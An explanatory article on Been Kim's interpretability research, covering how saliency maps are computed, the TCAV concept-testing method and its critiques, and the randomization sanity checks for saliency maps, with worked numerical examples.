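# Been Kim's interpretability work at Google Brain: TCAV and the critique of saliency maps

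## Kim's work at Google Brain and how saliency maps are made

Been Kim is a machine learning researcher who works on interpretability, the study of how to make a model's behaviour or inner workings understandable to people. She earned a master's degree and a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with a 2015 thesis on interpretable models for collaboration between people and machines. By June 2017 she was publishing from Google. An older Google Research staff profile, *Been Kim*, lists her as a research scientist at Google Brain, the company's deep learning group. Google merged Brain with DeepMind in 2023, and Kim lists her current position as senior staff research scientist at Google DeepMind.

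Two papers presented at conferences in 2018 made much of Kim's reputation. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced TCAV, a test of whether a classifier relies on a concept that a person names, such as stripes. Kim is the first of the paper's seven authors. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) asked whether saliency maps, a popular kind of explanatory picture, depend on the model they are meant to explain. Julius Adebayo is the first of that paper's six authors and Kim is the last. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last is usually a senior member of the team, so the second paper is probably more Adebayo's work than Kim's.

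### Explaining a model that already exists

Both papers try to explain a trained image classifier without changing it, which researchers call post-hoc explanation. The alternative is to build a model that people can understand from the start, such as a linear model with only a few non-zero weights or a small decision tree, whose rules a person can follow one by one (is the patient over 30?).

Kim's early work built interpretability into the model itself. In 2014, she published the Bayesian Case Model with Cynthia Rudin and Julie Shah. It groups data points by their resemblance to typical examples and uses those examples as the explanation. Kim and Doshi-Velez (2021) point out in *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability* that the model and its explanation are the same thing in a model like this.

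A post-hoc explanation is separate from the model it explains, and it can be wrong about that model. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, but note that switching to a readable model may be burdensome for someone who already has a network that works well. The difficulty is hard to avoid with images. Kim and Doshi-Velez observe that convolutional networks, the standard design for image recognition when they wrote, beat other models by a wide margin and remain hard to interpret. They add that by looking inside a finished model, the user may find a fault nobody was looking for. Their example is a cash machine detector whose explanation highlights the person standing in front of the machine.

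### Three levels of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that the field judged explanations largely by a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present a system in terms a person can understand, and argued that people need it when they cannot write down everything they want from a system. For instance, nobody can list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail. Sorting letters by postcode needs no explanation, because engineers have tested the problem thoroughly and mistakes do little harm.

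Their paper sets out three levels of evaluation, which differ in who takes part and what they do.

At the most demanding level, real users carry out the real task, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call the end task. If the explanation is supposed to help doctors diagnose a disease, then doctors make diagnoses with it, and the experimenter records whether they do better. As a baseline, Doshi-Velez and Kim use how much an explanation written by another human would have helped.

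Experiments with specialists are slow and expensive, so the next level tests people on a simplified task, and they often don't need to be specialists. The experimenter might show them two explanations and ask which is better. In a more demanding version, the experimenter gives them an input and an explanation and asks them to predict the model's output, or gives them the output as well and asks what would have to change in the input to alter it.

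The least demanding level of evaluation involves no people. The researcher computes a proxy for quality, such as how few features a model uses. This measurement is only as good as the evidence that the proxy tracks human understanding, and Doshi-Velez and Kim say researchers should first gather that evidence through experiments with people. They leave open which proxies suit which real tasks.

### Activations, logits and gradients

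An image enters a classifier as a list of numbers, x, with one number for each colour channel of each pixel. Each layer of the network turns the list it receives into a new list of numbers, called the layer's activations. Many layers include a step called a ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input, so its activations form a stack of grids, called feature maps, that keep the rough layout of the image.

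The last layer gives each class a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of the exponentials over all classes.

The methods below usually explain the logit rather than the probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave the reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, where they generated artificial images to represent a class. The probability of "dog" can rise just because the score for "cat" falls, even if the logit for "dog" stays the same.

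S(x) denotes the logit of the class to be explained. The gradient of S with respect to the input lists one number, ∂S/∂xᵢ, for each input feature, which is the rate at which the logit changes when that feature changes slightly. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes the whole list in a single pass from the output back to the pixels.

### Seven ways to make a saliency map

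A feature attribution method gives each input feature a number meant to show its importance to a prediction. When the input is an image, a saliency map displays these numbers as a picture in which the important pixels stand out.

**Gradient.** The simplest map is the gradient itself:

Eᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ

Simonyan and colleagues motivated the use of the gradient with a linear model, in which the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any one image, and the gradient gives the weights of that function. They set each pixel in the map to the largest absolute gradient value among its colour channels. With some colour segmentation added, the maps located objects in a 2013 competition with a 46.4% error rate, against 29.9% for the winner, although the network had been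 trained only on image labels, without object positions. The maps therefore carry information about where an object is, but this result doesn't establish that they show which pixels the network relied on.

Raw gradients look noisy, and they can vanish even for a feature that has already affected the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the second problem with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though only x could have raised the output.

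**Gradient times input.** Here one multiplies each gradient by the value of its feature:

Eᵢ = xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

The resulting pictures are sharper, though some of the sharpness may come from the photograph itself. If 0 encodes black, the product is also 0 at every black pixel, so a black ball on a white background is never highlighted, however much the classifier relies on it. Multiplying also doesn't solve the problem with the flat function above, since 2 × 0 is still 0.

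**Integrated Gradients.** Sundararajan and colleagues choose a baseline input x̄ that stands for the absence of evidence, usually a black image. They move in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and average the gradient along the way:

Eᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

For the flat function with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average is ½, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the rise in the output. In general, the attributions add up to S(x) − S(x̄), a property called completeness. In practice, computing the integral takes 20 to 300 evaluations of the network.

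**SmoothGrad.** Kim is a co-author of this one. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, noticed that the gradient at a pixel can swing sharply between two images that look identical to a person. They therefore add random noise to the image several times, make a map for each noisy copy and take the average:

E = (1/n) × Σ M(x + noise)

where M is the map one started with and the noise comes from a normal distribution. Noise of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values looked best to them, and beyond about 50 copies the picture hardly changed. Since M can be any of the gradient-based maps, SmoothGrad is really an add-on, and the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) classes it as post-processing. The same review cites a later analysis which concluded that the procedure does not in fact smooth the gradient of the prediction function, so the original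 account of why it works is in some doubt.

**Guided Backpropagation.** Jost Tobias Springenberg and co-authors proposed this method in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014). It alters the backward pass at every ReLU. Ordinary backpropagation lets the backward signal r through wherever the ReLU was active, meaning that its input was positive. Guided Backpropagation demands in addition that r itself be positive:

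signal passed on = r if the ReLU was active and r > 0, otherwise 0

The result is crisp, but it is no longer the gradient of any particular function. Springenberg and co-authors call it an "imputed version" of the gradient.

**Grad-CAM.** Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work with the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Call its feature maps A¹, A² and so on. For each map Aᵏ they average the gradient of the logit over all positions in the grid, which yields a single weight αₖ. They then add up the maps using those weights and discard whatever is negative:

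E = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

This produces a coarse map, 14 by 14 cells in the networks they describe, which they enlarge to the size of the image. The maps separate classes well. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for "cat" and "dog" each cover the right animal.

**Guided Grad-CAM.** Guided Backpropagation has the opposite character. It shows fine detail such as stripes and whiskers, but its maps for "cat" and "dog" are nearly the same. Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the two pictures together, pixel by pixel, to get the detail of one and the selectivity of the other:

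E = enlarged Grad-CAM map × Guided Backpropagation map

### A worked example

For example, a model with two inputs and no hidden layers might compute f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂. Its output is 6 − 1 = 5 at x = (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline, (0, 0).

The gradient is (2, −1). It is the same at every input, so SmoothGrad, which averages gradients at nearby points, also returns (2, −1). Gradient times input gives (3 × 2, 1 × −1) = (6, −1). For Integrated Gradients, the gradient is constant along the path, so its average is again (2, −1), and multiplying by the distance from the baseline gives (6, −1). These numbers sum to 5, as completeness requires.

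The two methods agree here because the model is linear. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) prove that gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline coincide for any linear model. Adebayo and colleagues give half this value for Integrated Gradients because their derivation for linear models has a stray factor of α inside the integral, which turns w into w/2. Applied here, their formula would give (3, −0.5), which sums to 2.5 and violates completeness.

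The gradient and the product measure different things, and they can rank features differently. Ancona and colleagues imagine an investor who puts $100,000 in one investment and $1,000 in another, and whose capital in ten years will be 1.05 times the first amount plus 10 times the second. The gradient, (1.05, 10), is larger for the second investment, so the next dollar should go there. The products of gradient and input are $105,000 and $10,000, so most of the final capital comes from the first.

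Guided Backpropagation needs a ReLU to act on. Suppose each input passes through one first, so that f(x) = 2·ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂). At (3, 1) both units are active, the output is still 5 and the gradient is still (2, −1). But the signal coming back to the second unit is −1, and Guided Backpropagation blocks it. The map becomes (2, 0), and the evidence against the class has disappeared. (Grad-CAM has no counterpart in so small a model, since it requires convolutional feature maps.)

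### From numbers to pictures

The way a map's numbers are turned into colours affects what a viewer sees. A map can show positive and negative values in different colours, or show only absolute values. Smilkov and colleagues found absolute values clearer for photographs, where the sign may depend only on whether an object, such as a ball, is darker or brighter than its background. The sign is more informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black. Adebayo and colleagues rescale every map to run from −1 to 1, and note that this can hide a property such as completeness, which a viewer usually could not see anyway.

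The people who designed these methods had no correct map to compare theirs with. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged this and judged SmoothGrad by looking at 200 images. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a faulty attribution method from a faulty model, so they relied on axioms such as completeness. Ancona and colleagues warn against judging maps by eye because people prefer explanations that match what they already expected, even if another map reflects the network's behavior more closely.

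Selvaraju and colleagues ran studies in which untrained users who saw Guided Grad-CAM maps could tell a stronger network from a weaker one, even when both made the same predictions. This is evidence at the second of Doshi-Velez and Kim's levels, and it is better than most methods had. But Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps from some methods, including Guided Grad-CAM, barely change when random numbers replace the network's weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar failure in several other families of interpretability methods.

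## TCAV: testing whether a model uses a concept

A saliency map shows where the important pixels are in a single image, but not what the network found there. If the map of a zebra is bright along the flank, the network might be responding to the stripes or to the shape of the body. Someone who wants to know about zebras in general has to look through many maps and guess. Kim and colleagues designed TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) so that a person could choose a concept and get one number for a whole class. They wanted it to work for any concept, including ones nobody had in mind when training the network.

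### The procedure

1. Collect pictures that show the concept (striped objects, for example) and a set of random pictures. They don't have to come from the network's training data.
2. Choose a layer, run both sets of pictures through the network and record the activations at that layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. Its boundary is a flat surface, and the direction perpendicular to that surface, pointing towards the concept pictures, is the concept activation vector (CAV). Scale it to length 1.
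4. For one picture of the class, such as a zebra, compute how fast the zebra logit rises as the activations move along the CAV. This is the directional derivative S = ∇h(a) · v, where a is the picture's activations, h is the part of the network that turns them into the logit, and v is the CAV.
5. Do this for every picture of the class. The TCAV score is the share of pictures for which S is positive.
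6. Repeat the whole process with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5.

The last step is necessary because the classifier always returns some direction, even if the "concept" pictures were chosen at random. A meaningless direction should give scores that scatter around 0.5. Kim and colleagues also halve the threshold for significance to correct for running more than one test.

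Related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have similar CAVs. To separate them, the analyst can train the classifier on one concept against the other instead of against random pictures, which gives a relative CAV. For stripes, the comparison set might contain dotted and meshed textures, and the score then measures whether stripes matter more than those textures. Many of the paper's results use relative CAVs.

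### A worked example

Suppose a layer has only two activations and the analyst has five zebra pictures. The table gives the gradient of the zebra logit for each picture and the value of S for two CAVs, each from a different draw of random pictures.

| Picture | Gradient | S with CAV (0.6, 0.8) | S with CAV (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | 0.2 | −0.2 |
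| 4 | (0.5, −1) | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| 5 | (2, 0.5) | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| TCAV score | | 4/5 | 3/5 |

The two CAVs are only about 16 degrees apart, but the score drops from 0.8 to 0.6 because picture 3 is a borderline case and its sign flips.

The score also doesn't measure the size of the effect. With the first CAV, picture 5's response is eight times as strong as picture 3's, but each counts as one. If every gradient were a thousand times smaller, the score would still be 4/5. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that stripes account for 80% of the model's output.

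The t-test doesn't help with this, since it only tests whether the average score differs from 0.5. If 500 runs give an average of 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error is 0.1/√500, or about 0.0045, so t is 0.02/0.0045, or about 4.5. That is highly significant, although the concept raises the logit for barely more than half of the pictures. With 50 runs and the same average and standard deviation, t would be about 1.4 and the result would not be significant. Significance therefore depends partly on the number of runs, which the analyst chooses.

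Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, found that this is a problem in practice. They tested concepts on classes that seemed unrelated to them, such as texture on great white sharks and colour on aprons, and the t-test gave a significant result in 100% of cases. They replaced it with a permutation test. They shuffled the labels that mark which pictures show the concept, trained CAVs on the shuffled labels, and counted how often these CAVs scored at least as far from 0.5 as the real one. With this test and a correction for multiple tests, the false positive rate fell to 0%. They chose the unrelated pairs by intuition, so a few of the "false" positives may have been real, but that can hardly explain all of them.

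### Results in the TCAV paper

Kim and colleagues applied the method to GoogLeNet and Inception v3, two widely used image classifiers. Stripes mattered for classifying zebras, red for fire engines and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. The concept "female" was highly relevant to aprons, and ping-pong balls were associated with a particular race. Other researchers had already noticed the ping-pong association by inspecting examples. The networks had not been trained to predict gender or race. For dumbbells, 30 pictures per concept from an image search were enough to identify "arms" as the most important concept tested.

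Nearly all of these results match what people already suspected. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because Ancona and colleagues' warning about judging saliency maps by eye applies here too.

A controlled experiment provides better evidence. The researchers took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption into each image. They then trained four networks, each on a version of the data with a different share of the captions replaced by random words. A network could learn to classify by the picture, the caption or both. To find out which, they measured its accuracy on pictures without captions. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture, and the TCAV scores were consistent with this. For cucumbers, the networks trained on less reliable captions were more accurate on pictures without captions, and their TCAV scores for the picture concept were also higher. This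 accuracy is only an approximate ground truth, because it measures whether the picture is sufficient, not how much it contributes when a caption is also present.

Kim and colleagues then showed saliency maps from two of the four networks to 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The maps came from two methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task, a participant saw four images with their maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the model. Participants identified the more important concept correctly 52% of the time, against 50% by chance. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

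This result is often useful as a warning about saliency maps, but it doesn't compare them with TCAV, because the participants did not work with TCAV scores. A later paper, *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 2022), gives some reason for caution about concepts as well. It asked 125 people to predict a model's output. Participants given explanations made of eight weighted concepts were right 64.8% of the time on average, compared with 60.0% for those shown example images, and individual results varied widely. These explanations were not TCAV scores either, but the results suggest that familiar concepts do not by themselves make a model easy to predict.

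The TCAV paper's medical experiment tested a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). At level 4, the signs doctors look for had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one. At level 1, the model was also sensitive to a type of aneurysm that normally indicates a higher level. The model was already known to often grade level 1 cases as level 2, which fits this result. The doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight at level 1. TCAV could plausibly help an expert in this way, but the evidence is one doctor's comments, and the researchers did not test whether correcting the model improved it.

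### Choosing examples and layers

A CAV depends heavily on the pictures that define it. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained CAVs for 32 concepts in a scene classifier, once with pictures from the ADE20k dataset and once with pictures from Pascal. The concept classifiers performed well in both cases, but the two CAVs for the same concept pointed in very different directions. Their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) averaged below 0.1, and for "rock" it was −0.024. The researchers suspect that the datasets differ too much in content (dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images). They advise using example pictures that resemble the network's training data, and only concepts that are easy to learn. In one of their explanations, the concepts offered for "bathroom", such as "toilet" and "shower", were all harder to learn than "bathroom" itself,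 which makes it doubtful that the network builds its answer from them.

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues studied three further problems in *Explaining Explainability* (2024), partly using artificial images in which they controlled the colour, shape, texture and position of every object.

Different layers can give contradictory answers. In the researchers' artificial data, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on a class at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although the classifiers detected shapes with over 93% accuracy at every layer. They also proved that two CAVs can have exactly the same effect only if the part of the network between them has a very special form, such as a linear function, so some inconsistency is to be expected. Of the concept and class combinations they tried in an ImageNet classifier, 2.1% showed total disagreement between layers and 14% showed substantial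 disagreement. The remedy is to test several layers and distrust a result that appears in only one.

Concepts can also become entangled. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on data in which triangles were the only red shapes, then tested the class "striped triangles". Red got a high TCAV score, but the network correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, whatever their colour, so it probably wasn't using red. The CAV for red pointed partly in the direction for triangles. An analyst can look for entanglement by checking whether the cosine similarity between CAVs matches how the concepts are related.

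Finally, a CAV can depend on position. If the striped objects in the examples are all on the left, the CAV may represent "stripes on the left". In a convolutional layer, plotting the size of the CAV's entries at each position shows whether some regions dominate. Nicolson and colleagues exploited this dependence, using left-hand and right-hand CAVs to test whether a network's response to a concept depends on where the concept appears.

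They also applied these checks to a melanoma classifier. With random pictures as the negative set, CAVs for medical concepts were only 50 to 65% accurate. Using pictures in which a doctor had marked the concept as absent raised accuracy to 60 to 75%. But the CAVs for opposites, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, then pointed in more similar directions than CAVs for unrelated concepts, probably because the opposites shared the same negative pictures. Although many of the TCAV scores had looked sensible and were consistent across layers, Nicolson and colleagues concluded that nobody should interpret them.

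### Noisy directions and unstable scores

Even with good examples, a linear classifier may find the wrong direction, because the direction that best detects a concept is not always the direction in which the concept changes the activations. Suppose the activations are (c + d, d), where c is the concept and d is something unrelated. The best detector subtracts the second activation from the first, so its weights point along (1, −1), but adding the concept moves the activations along (1, 0). If a logit depends only on the second activation, with gradient (0, 1), the concept has no effect on it, but the logit's derivative along the detector's direction is −1 before scaling.

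Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose a pattern-based CAV, which for a concept that is either present or absent is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. In the example this gives (1, 0), provided that d is equally common in both sets. They tested it on synthetic birds, where a single body part defined each class, so a network had to use that part. The pattern-based CAVs gave the strongest possible TCAV result in all three networks, while ordinary CAVs did so in only one. Ordinary CAVs remain better at detecting whether a concept is present. The difference of averages does not solve entanglement, because if d is more common in the concept pictures, the direction will contain some of d too.

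The random pictures add another source of error. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, prove under mild assumptions that the variance of a CAV falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures. In most of their experiments, however, the TCAV score didn't settle down even as N grew. They attribute this to borderline cases like picture 3 above, whose sign can keep flipping however small the remaining error is. Averaging the scores from s independent runs reduces the variance as 1/s.

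Their practical advice follows from this:

- If the aim is a stable direction, for example to remove a bias from a model, use the difference of averages and put as many random pictures as possible into one run. This method is also about 46 times faster than logistic regression, according to earlier work they cite.
- If the aim is a stable TCAV score, divide the same pictures among several runs of modest size and average the scores.

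They add that the exact numbers need recalibrating for each new network and layer.

In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) dispute the advice about scores. Smaller runs have noisier CAVs, which pulls the average score towards 0.5. They prefer to train one CAV on all the pictures and replace the yes-or-no vote with a gradual one, so that a derivative near zero counts as about ½. If the standard error of S in the worked example were 0.4, picture 3's vote would change from 0.69 to 0.31 between the two CAVs, instead of from 1 to 0. In their mathematical model, one version of this score has the same average as the multi-run score but about a third less variance.

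The gradual vote looks like an improvement, but it still doesn't measure the size of the effect. It reflects how sure one can be that the effect is positive, so with enough pictures even a tiny effect would get a vote close to 1. To find out how much a concept matters, one still has to look at the derivatives.

### Sensitivity and use

A high TCAV score means that the logit usually rises when the activations move along the CAV. To conclude that the network uses the concept, one must also assume that the CAV represents only that concept and that adding the concept to a real picture would move the activations along the CAV.

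Kim helped show that this can fail in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019), on which she is the last author. The team trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and made 90% of the horizontal bars red and 90% of the vertical bars green. Changing a bar's colour made no difference to the network's predictions, but TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0, the highest possible.

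Their alternative measures the effect of an intervention:

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here f(I) is the classifier's output for image I, E is the average over images, and "do" means setting the concept C to present or absent while leaving everything else in the image alone. This is easy for the bars, which can be recoloured, but hard for ordinary photographs, so Goyal and colleagues trained a generative model to produce pairs of images that differ only in the concept. They could compute the true effect for pictures of bathrooms and showers with an object pasted in. In the least biased of these datasets, the true effect was 0.13, their better method estimated 0.154, and TCAV gave 0.723. The TCAV score is a share of images, not a change in probability, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two figures, but a reader could not easily have told from it that the effect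 was small.

A weakness of CaCE is that its generative model can learn the same correlations as the classifier, and add a car when it is supposed to add a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out, and for real photographs there is usually no true value to check the estimate against.

Pfau and colleagues made a similar comparison on images of lymph nodes, by changing the contrast by 3% and recording how the prediction changed. TCAV's derivatives for individual images had no significant correlation with the actual changes (−0.09). When they took a sizeable step along the CAV instead of using a derivative, the correlation was 0.85. This is a harsh test of TCAV, which Kim and colleagues designed for whole classes, but it suggests that part of the error comes from the derivative and is easy to fix.

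*ICON decomposition* (2026) lists correlated concepts and instability as the two main faults of CAV-based scores. Correlation between concepts matters most when people use the scores to look for unfairness, as *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) does for automated tests of second-language speech. In such cases a high TCAV score is a good reason to investigate further, ideally by changing the concept in some real inputs and checking whether the output changes.

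### Concept directions in language models

Reading a concept from activations with a linear classifier, or probe, is older than TCAV. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio published work on linear probes in 2016, which Kim and colleagues cite, and TCAV added the step of taking the derivative of the output along the direction. Researchers now use similar directions to study and control language models. In steering, they add a concept's direction to the activations while the model is running, for example to make its text more positive. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of CAVs also falls roughly as 1/N in a small language model, SmolLM2, so their advice to use many examples in a single run applies to steering too. The difference between detecting a concept and changing it also matters here. According to *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), deleting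 a detector's direction from the activations removes only the information that detector uses, while deleting the pattern removes the linear information about the concept.

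## Testing whether a saliency map reflects the model

Replacing a network's weights with random numbers erases everything it has learned. If the network's saliency maps look the same afterwards, they can't have been showing what it learned. Adebayo and colleagues based two tests on this idea.

### The two tests

The model randomization test compares the maps of a trained network with those of the same network after its weights become random:

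1. Compute the map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, which produces the logits, with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights remain.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

In another version, the researcher randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the rest intact, which shows which layers the map depends on.

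The data randomization test checks whether the map depends on the relationship between images and labels. The researcher shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it gets more than 95% of them right. The network can only do this by memorizing the labels, and it does no better than chance on new images. The researcher then compares this network's maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If the map for a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on random diagnoses, the map can't explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

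Adebayo and colleagues ran the first test on Inception v3, trained on the ImageNet photographs, and randomized it in 17 steps. They also ran both tests on a small convolutional network and a fully connected network, trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes).

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" measured the similarity between maps in several ways. Spearman rank correlation, computed with and without the signs of the pixel values, compares how two maps rank the pixels. For ImageNet, the paper added the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch, and a comparison of edge directions. Identical maps score 1 on these measures, and a real map compared with random noise scores close to 0.

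### Which methods passed

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps barely changed no matter how much of the network was randomized. For a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray, Guided Backpropagation produced practically indistinguishable maps before and after full randomization.

Grad-CAM passed less clearly than this summary suggests. Its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals, as measured by SSIM, as the maps from the two methods that failed.

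Integrated Gradients and gradient times input produced maps that still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of the network had been randomized. The rank correlation between the absolute values of the maps before and after randomization also stayed high. With the signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

A picture with four pixels, (0, 0, 5, 5), shows how this can happen. Suppose two unrelated networks have random gradients:

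| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| First gradient | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.8 |
| Second gradient | −0.2 | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.6 |
| First product | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | −4 |
| Second product | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | 3 |

If one ignores the signs, both products rank pixel 4 first, pixel 3 second and the black pixels last, so the rank correlation is 1. With the signs, pixel 3 is highest in one map and lowest in the other, pixel 4 is the reverse, and the correlation is −1. The absolute values of the gradients themselves have a correlation of −0.4, so the agreement comes entirely from the input. Even if pixels 3 and 4 had swapped ranks in one map, the correlation of the absolute products would be 0.78. (The −1 is an accident of this small example. In a large picture, agreements and disagreements in sign roughly cancel, which gives the value near zero that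 Adebayo and colleagues found.)

In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues also found that multiplying by the input carries the input's structure into the map. They add that conclusions about images do not transfer directly to text.

Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied that the method passes the test if one keeps the signs of its attributions. This is a fair defence of the attributions themselves, but many users look at their absolute values, which Smilkov and colleagues found clearer for photographs.

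### The comparison with edge detectors

An edge detector marks sharp changes of brightness in a picture without using a trained model. Yet Adebayo and colleagues found its output strikingly similar to some saliency maps, especially those of Guided Backpropagation. A viewer who expects a classifier to rely on the bird in a picture may accept an outline of the bird as an explanation.

Adebayo and colleagues trace the resemblance between saliency maps and the output of an edge detector to the structure of convolutional networks. Suppose a network slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active ReLUs. In a uniform area, the pattern of active ReLUs is the same around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern changes and the gradient changes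 with it, so the edge shows up even if the filter's weights are random. They only suggest that something similar happens in deeper networks.

### Disputes about the tests

A saliency map that is supposed to explain what a model learned must pass these tests, but passing is far from enough. A method that drew the network's first few thousand weights over the image would produce a completely different map after randomization, yet neither map would explain anything.

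A saliency map can also have the opposite fault and change when the model's behaviour doesn't. *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017, with Kim as last author) demonstrated this by adding a constant to every input and adjusting the network's first layer to cancel it, so the predictions stayed the same. For example, the earlier model f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ outputs 5 at (3, 1). If every input rises by 1, the equivalent model is 2x₁ − x₂ − 1, which also outputs 5 at (4, 2). The gradient is still (2, −1), but gradient times input changes from (6, −1) to (8, −2). Integrated Gradients also changes to (8, −2) if the baseline stays at (0, 0), but remains (6, −1) if the baseline shifts with the inputs.

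Failing the tests can also be misleading. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that an MNIST image contains nothing except the digit. A random network may also respond to the digit, in which case its map should look like the trained network's. They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the image. In one, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one, so it passed. It also passed their other tests, as did the plain gradient.

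Yona and Greenfeld compared only two methods and judged these results by looking at example maps, but their experiments still show that Guided Backpropagation can depend on the model. Later work by Adebayo's group supports a narrower criticism, again finding that the method is insensitive to the higher layers of a network trained on ImageNet.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems. One is that the test rewards noise. For a patch of two maps, SSIM contains the product

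(2μ₁μ₂ + c)/(μ₁² + μ₂² + c) × (2σ₁₂ + d)/(σ₁² + σ₂² + d)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average values in the patch, σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances, σ₁₂ is the covariance, and c and d are constants. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so the product is close to its minimum and the "method" gets an excellent score. Gradients of deep networks are noisy, which gives them an advantage.

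The other problem is that randomizing from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no weights above them can make the network respond to it, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after the upper layers are randomized. Strong activations in the lower layers also tend to remain dominant through the random layers above them. If two groups have the same number of activations but those in one group are ten times as strong, the formula Binder and colleagues derive gives only about a 3% chance that the weaker group outweighs a positive contribution from the stronger one.

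They also tested the maps by blurring the regions each one ranked highest and recording how far the class probability fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output among the inputs layer by layer, clearly beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients. Several members of the team helped invent LRP, and blurred photographs are unlike anything the network saw in training, so this ranking isn't decisive either. But the argument about noise doesn't depend on this ranking. Binder and colleagues conclude that randomization can show whether a map responds to the model at all, but that researchers shouldn't use it to rank the methods that pass.

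Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. The first repair averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, which removes some of the advantage of noisy methods. The largest gap in SSIM between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The second repair randomizes the whole network at once and measures how much more disordered the map becomes:

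score = (H(random) − H(trained)) / H(trained)

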